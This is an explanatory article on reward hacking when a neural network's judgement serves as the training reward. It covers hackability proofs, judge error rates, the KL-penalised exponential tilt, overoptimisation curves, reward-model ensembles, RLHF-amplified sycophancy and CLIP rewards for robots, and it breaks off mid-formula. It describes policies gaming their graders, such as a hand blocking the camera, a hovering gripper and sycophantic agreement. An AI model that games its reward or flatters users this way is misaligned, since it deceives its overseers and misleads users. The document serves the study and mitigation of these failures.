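# Reward hacking when a model's judgement is used as the reward

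## How a learned reward is used, and the ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error, for example to teach a robot to handle objects or to turn a language model into an assistant. Each attempt at a task receives a numerical grade, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make attempts with high grades more frequent. In the textbook version, the reward comes from the environment, like the score in a video game. In practice, it is often the output of a separate neural network that grades a record of the attempt. Because these grades contain errors, the system can raise its reward either by doing the task better or by producing more of the attempts that the network overrates. Researchers call the latter reward hacking.

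### The training loop

The system being trained is called the *policy*. It is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. For a robot, the situation is a camera image, perhaps with the angles of its joints, and the action is a small movement. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. One complete attempt, such as a robot episode or a written answer, is called a *rollout*.

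Training repeats a cycle in which the current policy produces a batch of rollouts and the reward scores each one. For each rollout, the program works out which small change to the policy's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) would make that rollout more likely, then applies the change in proportion to the score. Most programs first subtract an average from the scores, so that below-average rollouts become less likely. The goal is a policy π with the highest possible expected reward E[r(x)], where x is a rollout drawn from π and r(x) is its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that dominated early large-scale work on language models. PPO also limits how far a single update may move the policy.

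The reward can arrive after every step or once, at the end of the rollout. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboReward* that a single score per episode has become standard in many robotic applications. When the score comes from a large network, scoring once per episode also takes far less computation than scoring every step.

The update depends only on a rollout's score, regardless of how the rollout earned it. If one rollout scores 0.9 because the robot did the job and another scores 0.9 because the arm hid a dropped part from the camera, training reinforces both equally. The policy also generates its own training data, so every update changes the rollouts that the reward model must grade next. A reward model that graded the early attempts well may soon have to grade attempts unlike any it has been given before.

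### Where the reward comes from

The oldest source of reward is a rule that a programmer writes by hand. For mathematics problems with a definite result, DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer in a box so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends such checks wherever possible because they are hard to manipulate. Rules for physical tasks are less reliable. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that decides whether an object is in place by tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image.

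A *reward model* is a trained network that scores answers in place of a rule. In the most common version for language models, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the network learns to score that answer higher. Liu and colleagues explain that developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as politeness or creativity have no single correct answer for a model to copy.

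Robotics groups also train reward models directly on scores. Lee and colleagues assembled 45,000 robot episodes with progress scores from 1 to 5 and trained a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text, to predict the scores. They wanted to save the labour of having a person grade every episode while the robot learns, or having an engineer tune a brittle formula through long trial and error.

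An engineer can skip this training by showing the rollout to an existing general model and asking in plain words whether the attempt succeeded. A model used this way is called a *judge*. It needs no new data, and the engineer can reuse it for other tasks by changing the prompt.

Large developers mix these sources. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage that uses three. Rules check the format of an answer and whether it follows instructions. A judge compares other answers with a reference answer, because a rigid rule would reject correct answers in an unexpected form. A reward model trained on human preferences scores answers to requests without a reference answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same mixture of rules and judges for a model that also handles images.

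Both Qwen reports credit well-designed rules with preventing reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, are less confident, because a rule that checks only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. The main limit of rules, though, is that they can't score some tasks at all. A compiler can't test whether an essay is helpful, and an ordinary kitchen has no sensor to detect whether a pot has its lid on. Learned rewards are used for tasks like these, where the reward itself is also hard to check.

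### The proxy in the place of the truth

The *true reward* measures what the designers want. The *proxy reward* is the signal the policy trains on instead. Wang and colleagues define an output's *proxy gap* as its true reward minus its proxy reward, so the gap is negative when the proxy overrates the output.

Treating a model's output as ground truth means that the training program uses the proxy in place of the true reward and is otherwise unchanged. If a judge returns 1, the update uses 1, whether the case was clear or borderline. The score has no margin of error attached, and the program has no step that discounts a doubtful grade.

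If the proxy is the only measure of success, engineers can easily overlook a policy that is getting better at producing overrated failures rather than at the task. They watch the average proxy reward during training, and it rises just as smoothly in either case. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only a VLM's verdicts as the reward. Over five runs, the VLM's reward rose but the arm never succeeded at the task. They could see the failure because a simulator can compute the true reward, which isn't available for a physical robot.

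Researchers who study the problem therefore keep a separate measure that is not used to train the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three stronger judges only for evaluation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, label each robot episode from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which their reward models never receive. The panel's judges are also models and can be wrong, so their scores are weaker evidence than the simulator's record. The panel can still reveal when a policy has improved only according to the judge used in training.

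### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected total under another. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

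J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two rewards rank at least one pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders. If J₁ is the proxy reward and J₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ increases J₁ but decreases J₂.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while the true values are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe here, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in strictly the opposite order to their true values. Small changes to the setup can make a proxy hackable again. If the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, a proxy that gives 1 for each room ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom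 above cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen is truly worth more (3 against 2.5).

Unhackable proxies are very rare when policies can vary continuously. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two rewards rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same expected reward, some small change in behaviour always raises one expected reward and lowers the other. A set of policies with room for small changes in every direction therefore contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders, which makes the rewards hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that on such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives all policies the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not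 help, because that set also has room for small changes.

Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that proof, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one straight line.

The theorem covers finite environments. It proves that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but doesn't give the probability that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their definition is also symmetric, so a proxy can count as hackable because it underrates an excellent policy, even though training on the proxy would hardly ever find that policy.

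*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than a base policy. This definition sets a clear threshold, but it excludes a policy that learns to fool its judge while doing the task no worse than before. Gumbsch and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a policy that exploits the reward function in unintended ways, and their robot arm fits this looser definition.

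### A judge that is right nine times in ten

Take a judge that answers pass or fail, worth a reward of 1 or 0. Its *true positive rate* is the share of successful rollouts that it passes, and its *false positive rate* is the share of failed rollouts that it passes. Let these be 90% and 10%, and let the policy succeed in 5% of its attempts, a plausible figure early in training. For 1,000 rollouts the counts are:

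| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real failure | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the mean reward is 0.14. But only 45 of the 140 rewarded rollouts, or 32%, are real successes. Failures are so much more common than successes that even if the judge wrongly rewards only a small share of them, they make up most of the rewarded rollouts.

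The 95 false passes need not do much harm if they have unrelated causes, such as a shadow in one rollout and an odd camera frame in another. Each one pushes the policy towards a failed rollout, but these pushes point in unrelated directions and tend to cancel, while the pushes from real successes agree and add up. With fixed error rates, a policy that succeeds with frequency s earns a mean reward of 0.1 + 0.8s. This rises with s, so the policy with the highest reward is still the one that always succeeds. The errors weaken the signal and slow training.

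Now suppose the false passes do have something in common. In one failure in ten, say, the gripper hovers in front of the target, so the object seems to be in place on camera. The judge passes 60% of these failures and about 4% of all others, which still averages to about 10%. The difference would not show up in the table above. It would show up during training, because hovering gets far more reward than other failures and the updates make it more frequent. If every failure eventually involves hovering, the mean reward is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.615. The policy still succeeds only 5% of the time, and only about 7% of the rewarded rollouts are real successes. An engineer who assumed the old error rates would infer a 64% success rate from that reward.

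The judge's false positive rate has risen from 10% to 60%, although its network and prompt have not changed. The rate is an average over the failures the policy produces, so it depends on both the judge and the policy. Even an accurate rate measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the judge's behaviour a thousand updates later.

The pair of rewards is also hackable in the formal sense. A policy that succeeds half the time, and fails in ordinary ways that the judge passes at the old 10% rate, is better than the hovering policy. But it earns only 0.50 from the judge, while the hovering policy earns 0.615.

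Missed successes matter too, though usually less. A judge that overlooks one success in ten at random slows the policy's learning a little, but one that rejects nearly every success leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from. Gumbsch and colleagues tune their judge's instructions to maximise the true negative rate (the share of failures that the judge correctly rejects) plus only 0.01 times the true positive rate. This penalises accepting failures far more than missing successes, but it also means that an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search sometimes settled on such an instruction and rarely moved on to a better one, so they ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

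### The KL penalty and the exponential tilt

The hovering policy behaves quite differently from the policy that training started with. The usual safeguard charges a price for such distance. Training then maximises

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the initial policy. The *KL divergence* is the average, over rollouts drawn from π, of log(π(x)/π₀(x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more probability on rollouts that π₀ seldom produced. The number β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty the best policy is degenerate: it produces the single highest-scoring output every time, and it would do so even if the reward were perfect.

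With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

This is the *exponential tilt*. π₀(x) is the probability of rollout x under the initial policy. The exponential multiplies that probability by an amount that grows steeply with the score r(x). A smaller β makes this growth steeper, and a very large β leaves the initial policy almost unchanged. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

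The objective is the average of r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over rollouts from π. Combining both terms under one logarithm gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the tilted policy. The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest exactly when π is the tilted policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether r comes from human preferences or automatic correctness checks.

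The proxy is the true reward plus an error, r(x) = r*(x) + e(x). The exponential in the formula therefore splits into exp(r*(x)/β) times exp(e(x)/β), so the error multiplies a rollout's probability in the same way that the true reward does. With β at 0.1, overrating a rollout by 0.5 makes it 148 times more likely relative to the others. An equal error on every rollout has no effect, because Z cancels it. A uniformly generous judge is therefore harmless under this formula, unlike one that is generous to a particular kind of failure.

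We can apply the tilt to the 1,000 rollouts in the table, treating each verdict as fixed. The 45 true passes and 95 false passes all score 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and stay in the ratio of 45 to 95 for any β. At β = 0.5, the policy succeeds 18% of the time and produces false passes 37% of the time. As β approaches zero, these figures approach 32% and 68%. Success levels off at six times its original rate, and two thirds of all rollouts are then failures that the judge accepts. Success and false passes rise together in a similar way on real robots, which Luo and colleagues explain with this formula.

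Matters get worse if some failures score higher than real successes. Let successes make up 5% of the initial rollouts and score 0.8, let 1% be failures that score 1.0, and let everything else score 0. The tilt then gives:

| β | Mean proxy reward | Real successes | Overrated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.05 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 20% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 40% | 59% |
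| 0.05 | 0.98 | 8% | 92% |

The proxy reward rises throughout the table, while true success climbs to about half and then collapses. Training past the peak is called *overoptimisation*, and experiments with reward models trained on human comparisons have produced curves of this shape. A real training run may not follow the formula closely, because it adjusts a network using a limited number of samples and, as Korbak and colleagues note, the network may be unable to represent the tilted policy. Training may therefore reach the overrated failures well before the network learns to succeed, as in the hovering example, where success stayed at 5%.

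The penalty slows the rise in scores, whether they are earned or mistaken. In this example a β near 0.2 would be a good choice, but an engineer couldn't identify it from the column of proxy rewards and would have to measure true success some other way.

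## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A person can recognise a backflip at a glance, but writing a formula that rewards one takes hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human comparisons instead to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They showed a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers, and its scores served as the robot's reward. The person gave about 900 answers in less than an hour. Developers later applied the same method to written text, and it became the standard way to train chat assistants on human preferences.

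### Fitting scores to choices

The person gives only a choice, while training needs a number for each rollout. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. If the reward model gives two clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the formula predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first scores 1 point higher, and to 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

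Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the sum of −log P over all the choices that people made, where P is the probability the model assigned to each choice. A prediction of 95% adds 0.05 to the sum if it is right and 3.0 if it is wrong, so training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

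The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves all the predictions unchanged. A reward model fitted this way can rank two answers to a request, but no fixed score means "good enough".

The comparisons also don't record why a person preferred an answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. This answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious. A reward model can predict the choice from any of these features. Unless the data contain enough short correct answers beside long wrong ones, length may earn reward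 by itself.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The policy instead placed the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the clips saw a flat image and could not judge depth.

The reward model may have predicted the raters' choices correctly, since they did approve of this picture. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error, and a test on held-out human choices would have counted it as correct. The fix had to change what the raters could see, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help them estimate depth.

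A reward model can also go wrong when every label is right. Christiano and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong, using the game's real score instead of a person to decide each comparison. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless, repetitive volleys. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of what the score measures. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep supplying comparisons as the policy changes. New comparisons would have helped with the hand only if people could also see the depth.

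### Replacing the human with a larger model

Asking people for the true reward at many points during training is expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They defined this "gold" model's score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 90% of these labels. The policy in most experiments had 1.2 billion parameters.

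They optimised against each proxy with reinforcement learning (PPO) and with *best-of-n sampling*, which samples n answers to a request from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the kept answers and the policy's ordinary answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n therefore takes a lot of computation long before it moves far from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

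One request in the tests was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked a passable answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for single requests fluctuate like this, and a clear pattern appears only in the average over many requests.

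### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote the gold reward R, measured as a gain over the initial policy, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They fitted R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where the constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak lies at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the curves gives the heights:

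| Method | Peak at d = | Gain at the peak | Gain back to zero at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/2b | a²/4b | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b·exp(a/b − 1) | exp(a/b) |

In best-of-n sampling, the whole gain in true reward disappears at twice the distance from the initial policy at which it peaks, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, the optimised policy is worse than the initial policy, even though its proxy score keeps rising.

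Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. Their curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not trust it near the start of training.

Larger proxies did better, and the constants changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a worked for every proxy, while b fell as the proxy grew. A smaller b moves the peak outwards and also makes it higher, as long as a is larger than b. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help.

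In a brief test, the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

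Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average gold reward is then

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, gold reward still rises, by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They had observed policies writing very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

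### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but varied the penalty in a separate experiment. A larger penalty kept the policy closer to where it began. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalty increased the proxy reward but did not measurably change the gold reward. Its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping an unpenalised run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

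Collecting new comparisons might raise the curve. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if developers split a run into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and each round covers a distance of d/k, the total gain is k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)), which simplifies to

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of renewing the reward model. It is consistent with what happened in Pong, but Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. New rounds also would not correct a mistake that people make every time. The experiments leave out rater errors because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example of such an error.

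### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimise as well. The policy's win rate against the dataset's answers, as judged by GPT-4, followed Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. A quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so it is better established that the win rate rises and then falls than that the formula contains a logarithm.

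Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

One argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is K can gain at most σ√(2K) on average, however good its information. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and don't help to choose among the rest. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log m), so even with perfect labels the gain grows only as √(log M). If K grows much faster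 than log M, the policy gets more room to exploit the proxy but no more information about which answers are good.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to the square-root curve to tell them apart, but the square-root curve fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

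Aouad and colleagues used labels from a model, and they selected or reweighted stored answers rather than training a policy. It is still unknown whether the rule holds for human choices and full training runs.

### Ensembles

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement equal to λ times the variance of the scores.

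Suppose four members of a reward model ensemble give a poor answer 0.2 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The mean is 0.34, the minimum is 0.2, and the mean with a disagreement penalty is 0.30 for λ = 0.5. Taking the minimum removes the fifth member's mistake, but it also ignores the other four scores whenever one member underrates a good answer.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Because human raters often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version in which they reversed 25% of the labels at random. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per request, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising disagreement led to no overoptimisation,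 but taking the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. With the minimum or the disagreement penalty, a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the remaining overoptimisation without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the policy's final performance.

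These methods depend on the members making different mistakes. If all five give the poor answer 0.9, the mean and the minimum are both 0.9 and the disagreement is zero. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found cases in which every member made similar errors and the policy exploited them. Ensembles still beat single reward models in their experiments. Ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs, the long first stage in which a network learns language, than when the members differed only in the final stage of training, as Coste and colleagues' did.

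The two results are compatible. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which favours no particular kind of answer, so their noise could not teach all five ensemble members the same preference for, say, length. If human raters tend to choose the longer answer, however, every network trained on their choices is pushed towards rewarding length, whatever its starting values. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys, has reduced the computing resources ensembles need by sharing most of the network between members or averaging their parameters. These changes do not by themselves make the members' mistakes more varied.

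### The problem in 2026

The policies in these early experiments were far smaller than current assistants, but the errors they exposed still occur. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe overoptimisation as a persistent problem and list long answers, heavy formatting and emojis among the features that policies exploit. They attribute the problem to the growing mismatch between a fixed reward model and a changing policy. To reduce it, they feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update part of the reward model after every training step. This raised the win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers.

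For each request, the update trains the reward model to prefer the answer it scored highest over the one it scored lowest, using no new human choices. This may help the reward model keep up with the policy's changing style. But if an answer scored highest because of its emojis, the update still treats it as the better answer.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, is harder to remove because raters may reward it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data published by the AI company Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. As with the robot hand, a reward model that learns this preference has predicted its raters accurately.

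Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes the tendency stronger. Take a request that contains a false claim, and let p be the share of the initial policy's answers that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of the exponential tilt's factor, exp(r/β), over the agreeing answers and m₀ its average over the others. After training, the share of agreeing answers is p·m₁/Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. The change is therefore

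p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Sycophancy grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. It hardly changes if the initial policy almost always or almost never agrees, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. When β is large and training changes the policy only slightly, the condition becomes that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than other answers.

A reward model's small preference for agreement can have a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose the initial policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores agreement 0.6 and correction 0.5. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the policy agrees 40% of the time if the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, and 65% of the time if β is 0.05.

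Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.3 and the other 10% score 1.0. Agreeing answers then average 0.37, so a developer who compared the averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy. With β = 1 it does, slightly, from 20% to 18%. Lowering β to 0.1 favours the few high-scoring answers so heavily that the policy agrees with the false claim 79% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. To rule them out, a developer would have to examine the highest-scoring answers as well as the averages.

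In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models that scored agreement above correction were common, and the difference in scores changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also cite a 2025 account from OpenAI that said a model's behaviour had worsened because short-term preference signals were given too much weight. The evidence on model size is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were more sycophantic, while *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference training increased sycophancy but greater size and training for reasoning reduced it.

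Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its initial level, so that the policy otherwise stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which claims are false, and raters who preferred the agreeing answer because they shared the user's belief cannot supply that information.

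## First experiments with image-text models as rewards

Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot needed about 900 human choices to learn one trick, and a different trick would have needed new choices. In 2023, several groups tried to replace the choices with a sentence describing the task. They used models that had already been trained on large collections of captioned images to match pictures with text. In the first experiments, a simulated humanoid learned poses that nobody had written a reward for, and larger models gave better rewards.

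### One space for pictures and sentences

The best known of these models, CLIP, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers that defines a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the other turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. Training on captioned images brings the directions of matching pairs closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. Afterwards, the vector for a new photograph of someone kneeling should point in roughly the same direction as the vector for the words "a person kneeling".

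Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this agreement as a reward. At each step they drew the robot's current position as an image and computed the cosine of the angle between the image's vector s and the vector g of a goal sentence:

R = (g · s) / (|g| |s|).

This *cosine similarity* is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The method is "zero-shot" because CLIP needs no further training for the task.

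The similarity also depends on things that have nothing to do with the goal, such as the background. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let b be the baseline's vector, scale all three vectors to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The new reward is

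R = 1 − ½ |α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g|²,

where proj(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If t is the distance from that point to g, and h is the distance from s to the line, this simplifies to

R = 1 − ½ (t² + (1 − α)² h²).

t covers the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling", and h covers everything else in the picture. At α = 0 both count fully and the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, while at α = 1 only t counts.

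Suppose a kneeling robot in front of an odd background has t = 0.2 and h = 1.0, and a standing robot in front of a plain background has t = 0.7 and h = 0.6. Cosine similarity scores the standing robot higher, at 0.58 to 0.48. With α = 0.5, the kneeling robot scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.71. But the projection can't recover differences that CLIP missed, so if two poses have almost the same vector, no value of α will separate them.

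### Eight poses for a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues began with two standard tasks. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and the episode normally ends when the pole falls. They removed that rule, because with it any positive reward would teach the policy to keep the pole up. The policy still learned the task from CLIP's scores. In MountainCar, a car must reach the top of a hill. Training failed with the original line drawing, but after they gave the car and the hill realistic textures, it succeeded every time for most values of α.

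They then trained a simulated humanoid to adopt eight poses. They described each pose with the first sentence they thought of and used plain cosine similarity as the reward. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per pose and counted those in which the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time steps as successes. They acknowledge that this evaluation was basic and might be biased.

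The way Rocamonde and colleagues selected policies makes the five perfect scores stronger evidence against reward hacking. For each pose, they judged the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. If CLIP had scored some strange posture that the policy could reach even higher, this selection would have favoured it.

They suspect that the humanoid's round feet make standing on one leg impossible. They blame CLIP for the other two failures, since a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing. The projection didn't help with any of the three. A reward that barely distinguishes two poses does little to train the policy toward the harder one, so these failures may also be mild cases of reward hacking.

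The success rate depended heavily on how the images looked. For kneeling, it was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% with both more realistic colours and a moved camera.

The size of the model also mattered. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the kneeling policy with four versions of CLIP. The success rate was 100% with the largest and 0% with the other three. Yet the agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels, measured with a statistic called EPIC distance, improved smoothly with size and did not predict the jump. The labelled images all came from a policy trained with the largest model, so they could not show which odd postures a policy would adopt if trained with a smaller one.

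### From similarity to pass or fail

A cosine similarity of 0.30 means little on its own. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the goal with other goals instead. For an image o and a goal l, they computed

p = exp(sim(o, l)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(o, l′)/τ),

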